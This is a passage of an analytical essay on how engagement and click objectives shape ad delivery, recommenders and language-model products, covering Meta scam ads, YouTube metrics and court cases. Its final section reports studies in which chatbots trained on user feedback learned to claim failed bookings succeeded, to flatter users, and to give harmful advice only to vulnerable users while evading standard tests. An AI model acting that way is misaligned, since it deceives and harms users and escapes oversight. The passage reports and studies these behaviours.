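On average, ads that used the system also reached about 10% fewer people and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the hair product ad, including the group the system was supposed to help. Imana and colleagues got better results for both users and advertisers by splitting the ad's budget, so at least some of the lost reach and added expense came from Meta's design.

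The settlement measures impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also doesn't cover every kind of opportunity. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raises the same concern about education, insurance and healthcare, and Imana and colleagues cite earlier evidence of bias in the delivery of education ads.

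### Fraudulent ads

In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, based on Meta's internal documents. Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, which earned the company about $7 billion a year. The $7 billion figure is the better guide to fraud, since the $16 billion includes ads for businesses such as illegal casinos, whose customers may know what they are buying.

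Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If 1,000 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them, although about 900 would be frauds. Banning them all would shut out about 100 honest businesses, so any threshold trades losses to users against losses to advertisers and to Meta.

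Meta charged advertisers more to win an auction if it suspected them of running scams but they fell below the threshold. Its staff called this policy "penalty bids". Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly.

A penalty may not be enough, because fraud is so profitable. An honest shop might make $10 on each $60 pair of shoes, while a fake shop sends nothing and keeps the whole $60. If each showing of an ad has a 0.5% chance of producing a sale, the honest shop can afford to bid 5 cents per showing and the fake one 30 cents. Even if Meta counted only half of the fake shop's bid, it would still win at 15 cents. An auction for conversions favours whoever earns the most from each one, which gives a large advantage to sellers who deliver nothing.

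According to a February 2025 document, managers also barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

### Why clicking on one scam can bring more

Meta also noted in its documents that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the software personalises ads to users' interests. Suppose it estimates that a woman has a 0.2% chance of responding to an investment ad, and she then clicks on a fraudulent one. If her click raises the estimate to 1%, an advertiser who values a response at $30 will bid 30 cents to reach her instead of 6. Other fraudsters with similar ads will also bid more.

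The estimate would fall again if she had clicked out of curiosity and ignored the next few ads, but it would stay high if she believed the ad and kept responding. The software can therefore concentrate scam ads on the people who fall for them, even though it has no information about who is gullible. Reuters doesn't report how many more such ads these people saw, so the size of the effect is unknown.

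The software can also help write the ads. Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, bought ads in which he asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Meta's AI tool suggested ten variants, one of which promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system", and offered to test them all and spend his money on whichever did best. He declined, but his own version still appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries. He told those who replied that it was a journalistic test.

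The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America and Santa Clara County in California filed suits in April and May 2026, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. Rhode Island became the first state to sue in October. Its Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta's targeting and optimisation tools helped advertisers find people likely to respond to fraud. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

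In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads, which had been shown billions of times in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta rejected the finding (Hindustan Times, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*).

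### What advertisers and users gain

Defenders of this software say it lets small firms find customers cheaply and shows people ads they care about. The evidence for the first claim is good. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) compared ads optimised for purchases with ads optimised only for clicks, in an experiment covering a very large number of advertisers. It counted only customers the ads had brought in. Without the purchase data, the median cost of gaining a customer rose by roughly a third, and small advertisers seemed especially likely to lose out. Some of the researchers worked at Meta.

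The evidence about effects on users is weaker. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used a long-running experiment in which Facebook showed no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. A survey of about 53,000 people found no significant difference between those with and without ads in how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook. Either the ads bother people very little, or useful ads make up for the annoying ones.

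This experiment compares ads with no ads, so it doesn't measure what optimisation adds. Its results also describe typical users, and the median would hardly change if a few people lost their savings. Someone who never saw a job ad wouldn't know they had missed it, so they wouldn't value Facebook any less.

If optimising for purchases rather than clicks makes it about a quarter cheaper for advertisers to find a customer, it may also make it cheaper for fake shops to find victims.

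### Separating the objective from weak enforcement

Scams existed long before conversion bidding, and a platform that showed ads at random would still show some. Meta's experience in China suggests that enforcement has a large effect on how many a platform shows. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Reuters doesn't mention any change in what the ads were optimised for during this period, so enforcement probably explains most of the fall and the rise.

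Requiring advertisers to prove their identity had more mixed results. Meta's tests found that such rules immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in places that had them, including Taiwan and Singapore. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the ads more often in other countries. Staff wrote that the revenue was "rerouted" and that the harm would be too. Weak enforcement let the ads in, but the software's objective determined where they were shown, as one would expect when software has a budget to spend and spends it in the next-best place available.

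The European Commission's suggested remedies for fraud mostly concern enforcement. The examples in Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată cu titlu preliminar că Meta a încălcat* include verifying advertisers, making scams easier to report and training reviewers, but not changing what the software optimises. Rhode Island blames both Meta's enforcement and its optimisation. The law professor Michael Yelnosky says in Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia* that a court will have to decide whether Meta did more than passively host the ads.

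The firm view explains the 95% threshold and the revenue limit well, because managers chose them. It is less convincing about the job ads, because nobody asked for ads for lumber jobs to go almost entirely to men. Better enforcement against dishonest advertisers wouldn't have helped either, because the ads were honest.

A platform could measure how much of the harm the objective causes by turning off conversion and click optimisation for a random group of new advertisers until it had verified them, while applying the same ban threshold to everyone. If scam reports per 1,000 impressions fell, or fewer people saw one scam after another, the difference would be due to the objective. Lowering the threshold for another random group would show how much stricter enforcement could achieve. The same comparison would work for honest job ads, but the platform would also have to turn off its relevance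 predictions, since Ali and colleagues found skewed audiences even for ads optimised only for reach.

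## How well the objectives were corrected

Blocking a dishonest advertiser doesn't change the ad software's objective. The benefit view includes the stronger claim that firms also find and fix errors in the objectives. Changing an objective may be as easy as LeCun expected, but telling whether the change helped is harder because it requires a measure of success other than the new objective.

### From watch time to satisfaction

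YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations in 2012 to discourage misleading videos. Critics inside and outside the company said this rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, as Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*. In 2016, YouTube changed the recommender to "focus on satisfaction", which it estimated from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

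Over the next few years YouTube added two internal metrics. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time reading and writing comments. The other was *quality watch time*, which was meant to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. In April 2019, the company was still deciding how to define it. Bergen and Shaw relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, who said the new metrics also influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers.

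In 2021, YouTube described a more definite measure called *valued watchtime*:

1. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars.
2. It counts the time they spent on the video as valued only if they give it four or five.
3. Engineers train a model on these answers to predict how everyone else would have answered.
4. They keep some answers out of the training and use them to check the predictions.

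Viewers judge the video with stars, but the metric still counts minutes. Suppose every viewer gives a five-minute repair guide five stars, while only 60% of viewers give a 20-minute prank video four or more. If they all watch to the end, the guide averages 5 valued minutes per viewing and the prank video averages 12.

### Who answers the surveys

Most viewers don't answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical. In this invented example, a video has 10,000 viewers, and its fans are ten times as likely to respond as anyone else:

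| | Viewers | Answers received | Share who would give 4 or 5 stars | High ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Others | 9,000 | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| Total | 10,000 | 190 | 36% | 117 |

Of the viewers who answered the survey, 62% liked the video (117/190), but only 36% of all viewers did. A model that can distinguish fans from other viewers can correct this by making a separate prediction for each group. It can't correct for differences missing from its data. For example, someone who feels she has wasted her evening might close the app without answering. Testing the model on answers held out of training wouldn't reveal the problem, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

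When few viewers answer the survey, the model also has to rely more on other information. If a video has 500 viewers and ten respond, the predictions for the other 490 must come from answers about other videos and from YouTube's data on the viewers, which presumably includes what they watch and click. A predicted survey answer may therefore be partly another summary of engagement.

Some problems would remain even if everybody answered. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw about a political channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers also organise campaigns against videos. In December 2018, large numbers disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest against the company's policies towards video makers. In both cases people may be reporting their feelings honestly, but a video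 that satisfies its audience can still be inaccurate or harm others.

### Inferring value from "See less often"

Twitter's "See less often" control was another source of judgements. Milli and colleagues took its use as a sign that someone didn't value a tweet. They used it as an *anchor*, a behaviour whose connection with value they assumed, and applied the method to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets.

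People rarely use such controls, but across millions of users there are enough presses to compare different kinds of behaviour. Suppose people press "See less often" on 2% of the tweets they click but don't value, and never on tweets they value. If they press it on 0.7% of all the tweets they click, then they didn't value 35% of those tweets (0.7/2) and valued the other 65%. Under the same assumptions, if they press it on only 0.14% of the tweets they reply to, they didn't value 7% of those and valued 93%.

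These rates are invented, but the results match the paper's estimates of 65% for a click and 93% for a reply. The estimates were 77% for watching a video and 84% for following a link. A platform could use such estimates in its ranking without anyone having to decide how many clicks a reply is worth.

Nobody can observe the 2%, because it depends on what people privately value. To estimate it, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter's algorithm chose with ones Twitter sent at random. They assumed that people valued half of the chosen notifications and none of the random ones. They warn that their estimate is rough. If Twitter had trained the algorithm to get clicks, people might click on its choices more often without valuing them more.

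An earlier version of the model put the value of a clicked tweet at 32%, below the 50% it started from. The researchers realised that people often click on a tweet to see what it is before they press "See less often", and adding this to the model raised the estimate to 65%. The change was sensible, but they looked for an error because the first answer seemed wrong, so their own expectations about value helped to determine the result.

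The estimate for replies is also doubtful. Someone who replies in anger may want to keep arguing and so not press "See less often". The method would then treat her angry reply as a sign that she valued the tweet.

Milli and colleagues didn't test their measure against engagement because they wanted it to differ from engagement. They suggest comparing it with survey answers and checking whether more people complain or leave when a platform uses it to choose recommendations. They leave those tests to later work, so the study gives a method for building a different objective but no evidence that using it would make users better off.

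### Human evaluators at YouTube

Surveys and controls don't help with viewers who enjoy false videos. YouTube accepts that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore considers trained evaluators' judgments of a video as well as viewers' responses. The evaluators follow published guidelines and consider whether the video delivers what it promises, what expertise its subject requires, and whether it is misleading or could cause harm. YouTube also consults experts such as doctors.

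YouTube trains software to imitate these judgements and applies it to the whole site. YouTube then promotes news videos with high scores and demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In this output-directed part of the system, the judgements can override clicks, watch time and survey answers.

YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. It says US watch time from recommendations of these videos, on channels viewers didn't subscribe to, fell by 70%. If YouTube's classification is accurate, this is good evidence that the recommender followed the new rule. The figure doesn't show whether people found similar videos elsewhere or believed fewer false claims.

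YouTube also reports that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. Since many advertisers avoid borderline videos, YouTube gives up little advertising revenue by showing fewer of them. The benefit view predicts this kind of result, in which a better product is also better for the firm. A change that improved what people saw but permanently reduced watch time would be a harder case, and YouTube's account doesn't include one.

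### Google's experiments on ignored ads

Google also found that its interests agreed with its users' when it ran experiments for longer. Its search advertising team wanted to measure *ads blindness*, people's learned tendency to ignore ads. Suppose a results page with two ads gets 10 ad clicks per 100 searches, and adding a third ad raises this to 13. A two-week launch test would favour the third ad. But if the ads are poor, people may learn to skip them, and after a few months the page with three ads might get only 9 clicks per 100 searches.

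Running the test for longer isn't enough to measure this learning, because click rates also change with the season and other site updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. After the test, Google shows both groups the same page again, so any remaining difference in their behaviour must come from what they saw before. During the test, it also shows the new page each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old one. In the example, the fresh sample would click 13 times per 100 searches and the people used to three ads would click 9 times. Both groups see the same page on the same day, so the difference of 4 clicks measures what the people used to three ads have learned.

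In ten such experiments, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this change depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the pages they led to. Since Google has measured such changes, a large platform would find it harder to argue that nobody can tell whether its recommender alters users' tastes.

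In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, and put more emphasis on whether people were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked at Google, say this was good for both users and the business.

The longer-run objective is still world-directed, because a click three months from now is an event in the world, just like a click today. It also gives Google a reason to influence people's habits. A system chosen for its long-run results would show more poor ads if they didn't teach people to ignore ads. Google's process therefore probably passes the test for steering, although here the steering gave people fewer and better ads.

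A longer horizon helps here because people who dislike the ads can stop clicking on them, which eventually lowers the metric. It may not help with habits that people regret but keep. If somebody opens a video app every night and wishes she didn't, a metric based on return visits would still count each visit as a success.

YouTube tells video makers that its algorithm aims to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in September 2026 that "we don't want to just assume that all time is valuable". According to PPC Land, he gave the example of someone who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. He described the objective as long-term value to the user, which YouTube measures by whether people return and feel that the service delivered value. He also said that the importance of each signal varies by person and device.

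Another YouTube employee conducted the interview, and the company published no data with it. Beaupré also said that YouTube wouldn't have launched a redesign of its desktop home page if the redesign had reduced viewership. PPC Land notes that YouTube's tool for testing titles still picks the winner by watch time per impression. So YouTube still uses watch time to make some decisions, although it no longer treats every minute as valuable.

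### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

Courts began to put more pressure on the companies in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child. It awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

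In March, a New Mexico jury also ordered Meta to pay a $375 million penalty for putting profits ahead of users' safety and harming children's mental health, according to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the total penalty there for harm to children had risen to $942 million by October.

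Several later cases ended in settlements. A second Los Angeles trial was due to hear two teenagers' claims against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, after TikTok and YouTube had settled with both teenagers. Meta then settled too, leaving Snap as the only defendant at the end of October, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). About 9,800 personal injury cases against the four companies were still pending.

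The largest settlement came in August, a few days into a federal trial in California. Meta agreed to pay 48 states and several territories up to $18 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* puts the guaranteed part at about $12.7 billion, with the rest depending largely on whether other platforms adopt similar protections. The guaranteed part averages $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* puts at $201 billion.

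Subject to a judge's approval, Meta also agreed to these changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend;
- no access to most of either service between midnight and 6 am by default;
- a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use;
- hidden "like" counts, and fewer notifications at night and during school hours;
- the option of a chronological feed and of turning off autoplay.

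The settlement lets Meta keep its personalised recommendations. A two-hour limit, like the shoe shop's advertising budget, restricts the software without changing its objective. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, compared the limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. He wanted Meta to address what it recommends to teenagers and objected that the agreement lets the company define harm, according to The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026).

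The chronological feed would remove the engagement objective for anyone who switched to it. But few people adjust their controls, so not many teenagers are likely to switch unless their parents do it for them. The limits may still help by giving teenagers more time for sleep and schoolwork, whatever is in the feed.

### Europe's case against viewing time

The European Commission has more power to demand changes to the software. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, very large services must assess the risks they create and take steps to reduce them.

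In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke this law. It said that rewarding people with new videos as they scroll could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, it reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, citing infinite scrolling and autoplay (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). These findings mostly concern how the apps present posts.

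In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* also warned that people who interact with videos about sadness or body image will get more of them, which can harm vulnerable users. TikTok offers a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. If a girl with an eating disorder presses the button on one dieting video but can't help watching the next three, the algorithm may show her more, although she has tried to say that she doesn't want them.

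The Commission's suggestions include relying more on what users explicitly say they want and no longer using viewing time as a signal, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. That would remove an outcome metric from the ranking. It would also leave TikTok with much less information, because its videos play automatically and even a skip is a short viewing time. The feed would have to rely on likes, follows and input from the few people who use the controls. Many users might find it worse, and TikTok would need experiments to learn whether the most vulnerable users were better off.

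### What the companies and their critics reply

Meta and the other companies deny that they designed their services to addict young people. Meta says it has been building safety tools for more than a decade, and it argued in the states' case that psychiatrists don't formally recognise social media addiction as a disorder. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", and it told Reuters that the November findings were "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

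The point about diagnosis is weak, because somebody can lose sleep over an app without having a recognised disorder. The companies' better argument is that experiments on feeds found no effect of ranking on adults' well-being. But those experiments measured averages, while the Los Angeles jury had to decide what had happened to one person who started using the services as a child, so neither result rules out the other. The verdict also doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking objective, because the plaintiffs blame other features too, such as autoplay and infinite scrolling.

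Masnick objects on free-speech grounds that such verdicts could weaken websites' legal protection for what their users post. A small forum that orders its posts by replies couldn't afford many lawsuits, even if it won them, so it might remove any post that could upset someone, including posts in which people with eating disorders support each other.

This objection is stronger against some remedies than others. A rule requiring platforms to demote sad videos would involve a government in deciding which lawful speech people see. A rule against using viewing time would apply regardless of a video's subject, though it would still affect how a company selects speech. Time limits don't favour one opinion over another either, but they reduce how much lawful speech a teenager can read. Even a remedy that avoids judging speech would not protect a small site from a lawsuit over its existing design.

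### Mostly new metrics

The firms mostly replaced one outcome metric with another or combined several. YouTube switched from counting views to counting minutes watched, then added ratings and return visits, while Google began measuring ad clicks over a longer period. Viewers' star ratings brought back some judgement of individual videos, but YouTube uses predictions of those ratings together with data on viewers' behaviour. Evaluators have more influence over news and health videos, where, as in Google Search, the standard depends less on each person's taste.

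The benefit view is right that firms corrected some serious errors without being forced to. But by the firms' own account, the clearest successes required little sacrifice, since demoting tabloid videos raised watch time and showing fewer mobile ads was good for Google's business. Facebook was willing to extend one of its fixes only if the loss of engagement was small. Firms also have little reason to publish the fixes they rejected, so the public record probably makes correction look easier than it is.

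YouTube's history gives some support to Christiano's prediction that repairs will become harder. The company could switch from views to minutes using data it already collected, but to estimate valued watch time it needed surveys, a model to predict the missing answers and a way to check that model. By 2026, the importance of each signal varied by person and device, which makes the objective harder for outsiders to examine. The added complexity may have improved recommendations, but YouTube hasn't published evidence that lets others judge. It could collect such evidence by asking a random sample of viewers the same questions before and after each major change, and paying them to answer so that the results didn't depend mainly on fans.

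## Whether language-model products are taking the same course

Recommenders and ad bidders choose among things people have already made. YouTube could promote a misleading boxing video only because somebody had uploaded one. A language model writes its own text, so if developers tune it to clicks or sales, it can produce a false claim that nobody supplied, worded for one reader.

A language model also has far more options than a feed. A feed might rank 1,000 candidate posts for a user, while a model writing a 20-word ad, with only ten plausible words at each position, could produce 10²⁰ different ads. Training won't explore most of them, and developers can limit how far it goes. But on the metric view, harm should grow with the power of the search, and a language model can search a much larger range of outputs.

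### Chatbots that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company made them more engaging:

1. Chai took GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversations made its replies bland.
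2. It labelled replies in past chats automatically. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards, or if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. A stricter label required both.
3. It trained a second, smaller model to predict these labels. A model that scores outputs in this way is called a *reward model*.
4. When a user writes, the chatbot drafts four replies and the app shows the one with the highest score.

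The scores don't change the chatbot itself, so the system works like a tiny recommender with four items to rank. Chai tested three versions on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| The app picks replies so that | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
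| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company that judged its chatbots by conversation length would have kept the first version, which prolonged conversations the most but did the least to bring people back. A company that judged them by retention would have kept the third. Asking for another reply is close to judging the reply itself, so this more output-directed label produced about twice the gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the true difference may be smaller.

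Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Ratings can therefore be uninformative as well as scarce if nearly everyone gives the top mark.

The company ran these tests itself on a model that is now very old, and the paper still has placeholders for a few numbers. Chai wanted people to return but didn't measure whether they were glad they did.

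### Ad text rewarded for clicks

Meta changed the language model itself. Its ad-buying tool has a feature that takes an advertiser's text and suggests variations, and the advertiser can choose up to five versions to run. The first model behind this feature, released in November 2023, learned to imitate examples of rewritten ads. Its objective was output-directed, since it did well if its text resembled the examples. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta then trained a version called AdLlama on clicks:

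1. Advertisers had often tested several texts for one ad while keeping the picture, title and audience the same. Meta took pairs of these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as better.
2. It trained a reward model on the pairs. In the standard method, if two texts have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the first is the better one is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 73%.
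3. The language model wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring texts more likely.

The quantity that the training maximised was

score − β × drift − α × length

where drift measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself, and β and α are weights that the engineers choose. Suppose a plain text about running shoes scores 2.0 with a drift of 0.1, and a more dramatic one scores 2.6 with a drift of 0.9. Leaving length aside, the dramatic text wins if β is 0.5 (2.15 against 1.95) and loses if β is 1 (1.7 against 1.9). The engineers can therefore decide how much of the enormous set of possible texts the training will use, as the firm view would expect.

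From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had click rates 6.7% higher, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. They also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

The shoe shop had nearly the same choice, between an editor's approval and sales. But Meta compared training on clicks with imitation, not with reinforcement learning on an editor's ratings. Training on ratings might have beaten imitation too, so the experiment doesn't show that clicks are the better reward.

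Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They measured success by clicks and by how much advertisers used the feature, so the results don't show whether the texts were accurate or whether the extra clicks led to sales. An advertiser still had to approve every text before anyone saw it. That check would be hard to keep if Meta generated and tested thousands of versions of an ad, as Zuckerberg plans.

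### Laboratory evidence of harm

Most of the evidence that such training causes harm comes from experiments in which other language models simulate the users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe. They retrained it over several rounds on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that simulated users gave its answers.

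In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users gave poor feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

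A thumbs-up is a judgement of the chatbot's answer, much like the editor's rating of an ad text. But the simulated users judged the answer without being able to check whether it was true, and an output-directed objective gives little protection when the judge can't check the output.

Another scenario resembled therapy. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to do harmful things, such as using drugs. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and to give harmful encouragement only to them. It did so even if the descriptions didn't call them gullible. A reviewer who read 50 of the chatbot's conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with one of these users (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for toxic answers and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to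 hear, didn't detect the change.

Williams and colleagues instructed some simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. They reply that a small minority is enough for a model to learn the behavior, and it seems likely that some people do reward chatbots for agreeing with them. The finding that a model can target such users while behaving normally with others is more worrying for product testing, because launch tests usually compare averages, which can hide harm to a small group.

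El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for buyers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two statements for a political candidate or two posts about a news story. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning texts and, in a second method, also on the reasons the simulated people gave. The next table shows the share of harmful texts before and after training by the second method. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. The last column shows the relative change in that repeat, averaged over both methods.

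| Harm | Qwen | Llama | Average change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | +18% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% | 0% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% | +9% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% | −6% |

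In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The model generated this claim itself instead of selecting it from claims that sellers had supplied.

The percentages in the paper's summary are relative increases, which make the effects sound larger than they are. The reported 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% for Llama, or about three more pitches among the 1,024 tested. A rise of that size would still mean roughly 3,000 more misleading ads in every million. Harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original with the first audience, but in only 13 of 20 with the second. Populism and misrepresentation increased on average with both audiences, so the evidence for them is stronger.

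In one test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which suggests that the gain in appeal was real. GPT-4o classified texts as harmful or not, and its labels mostly matched human ones on a sample of 100. But the simulated buyers never received a product, so they could not return it or complain. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented facts. The experiment therefore leaves out the correction that the benefit view relies on, although an ad system that counts purchases and ignores returns leaves it out too.

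El and Zou also tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's service, but OpenAI's safeguards rejected the job. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their experiments, OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of how this happened.

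OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from predicted user feedback, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.8. The totals depend on the weights:

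| Weights (main signal, user feedback) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its own. But the example shows how a modest shift in the weights can change which answer the training favours, as happened with reshares in Facebook's ranking score.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The automatic tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

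In 2012, YouTube changed its metric because staff judged the results to be bad. People at OpenAI made a similar judgement about its model before the launch, but the company followed the metric. This is good evidence that launch tests can push a language model in a direction that its developer's own rules discourage. It is weaker evidence about outcome metrics such as viewing time, because a thumbs-up is a rating of an answer rather than an outcome. OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in its launch tests, but it doesn't say how much these influenced the decision.

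The speed of OpenAI's correction is some evidence for the benefit view. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Facebook took two years to reduce the weight of reshares. A fawning answer may be easier to recognise than a bad feed, because the user can read the whole answer but can't see which posts the ranking left out. A correction this fast is less likely if a model misleads only a few vulnerable users, as happened in the therapy experiment.

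OpenAI said it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when launch tests look good, which formally allows human judgement to override the metrics. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube and Google made the same change, and it has the same weakness, since a company has to find a measure that represents long-term satisfaction.

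### Why language models might take a different course

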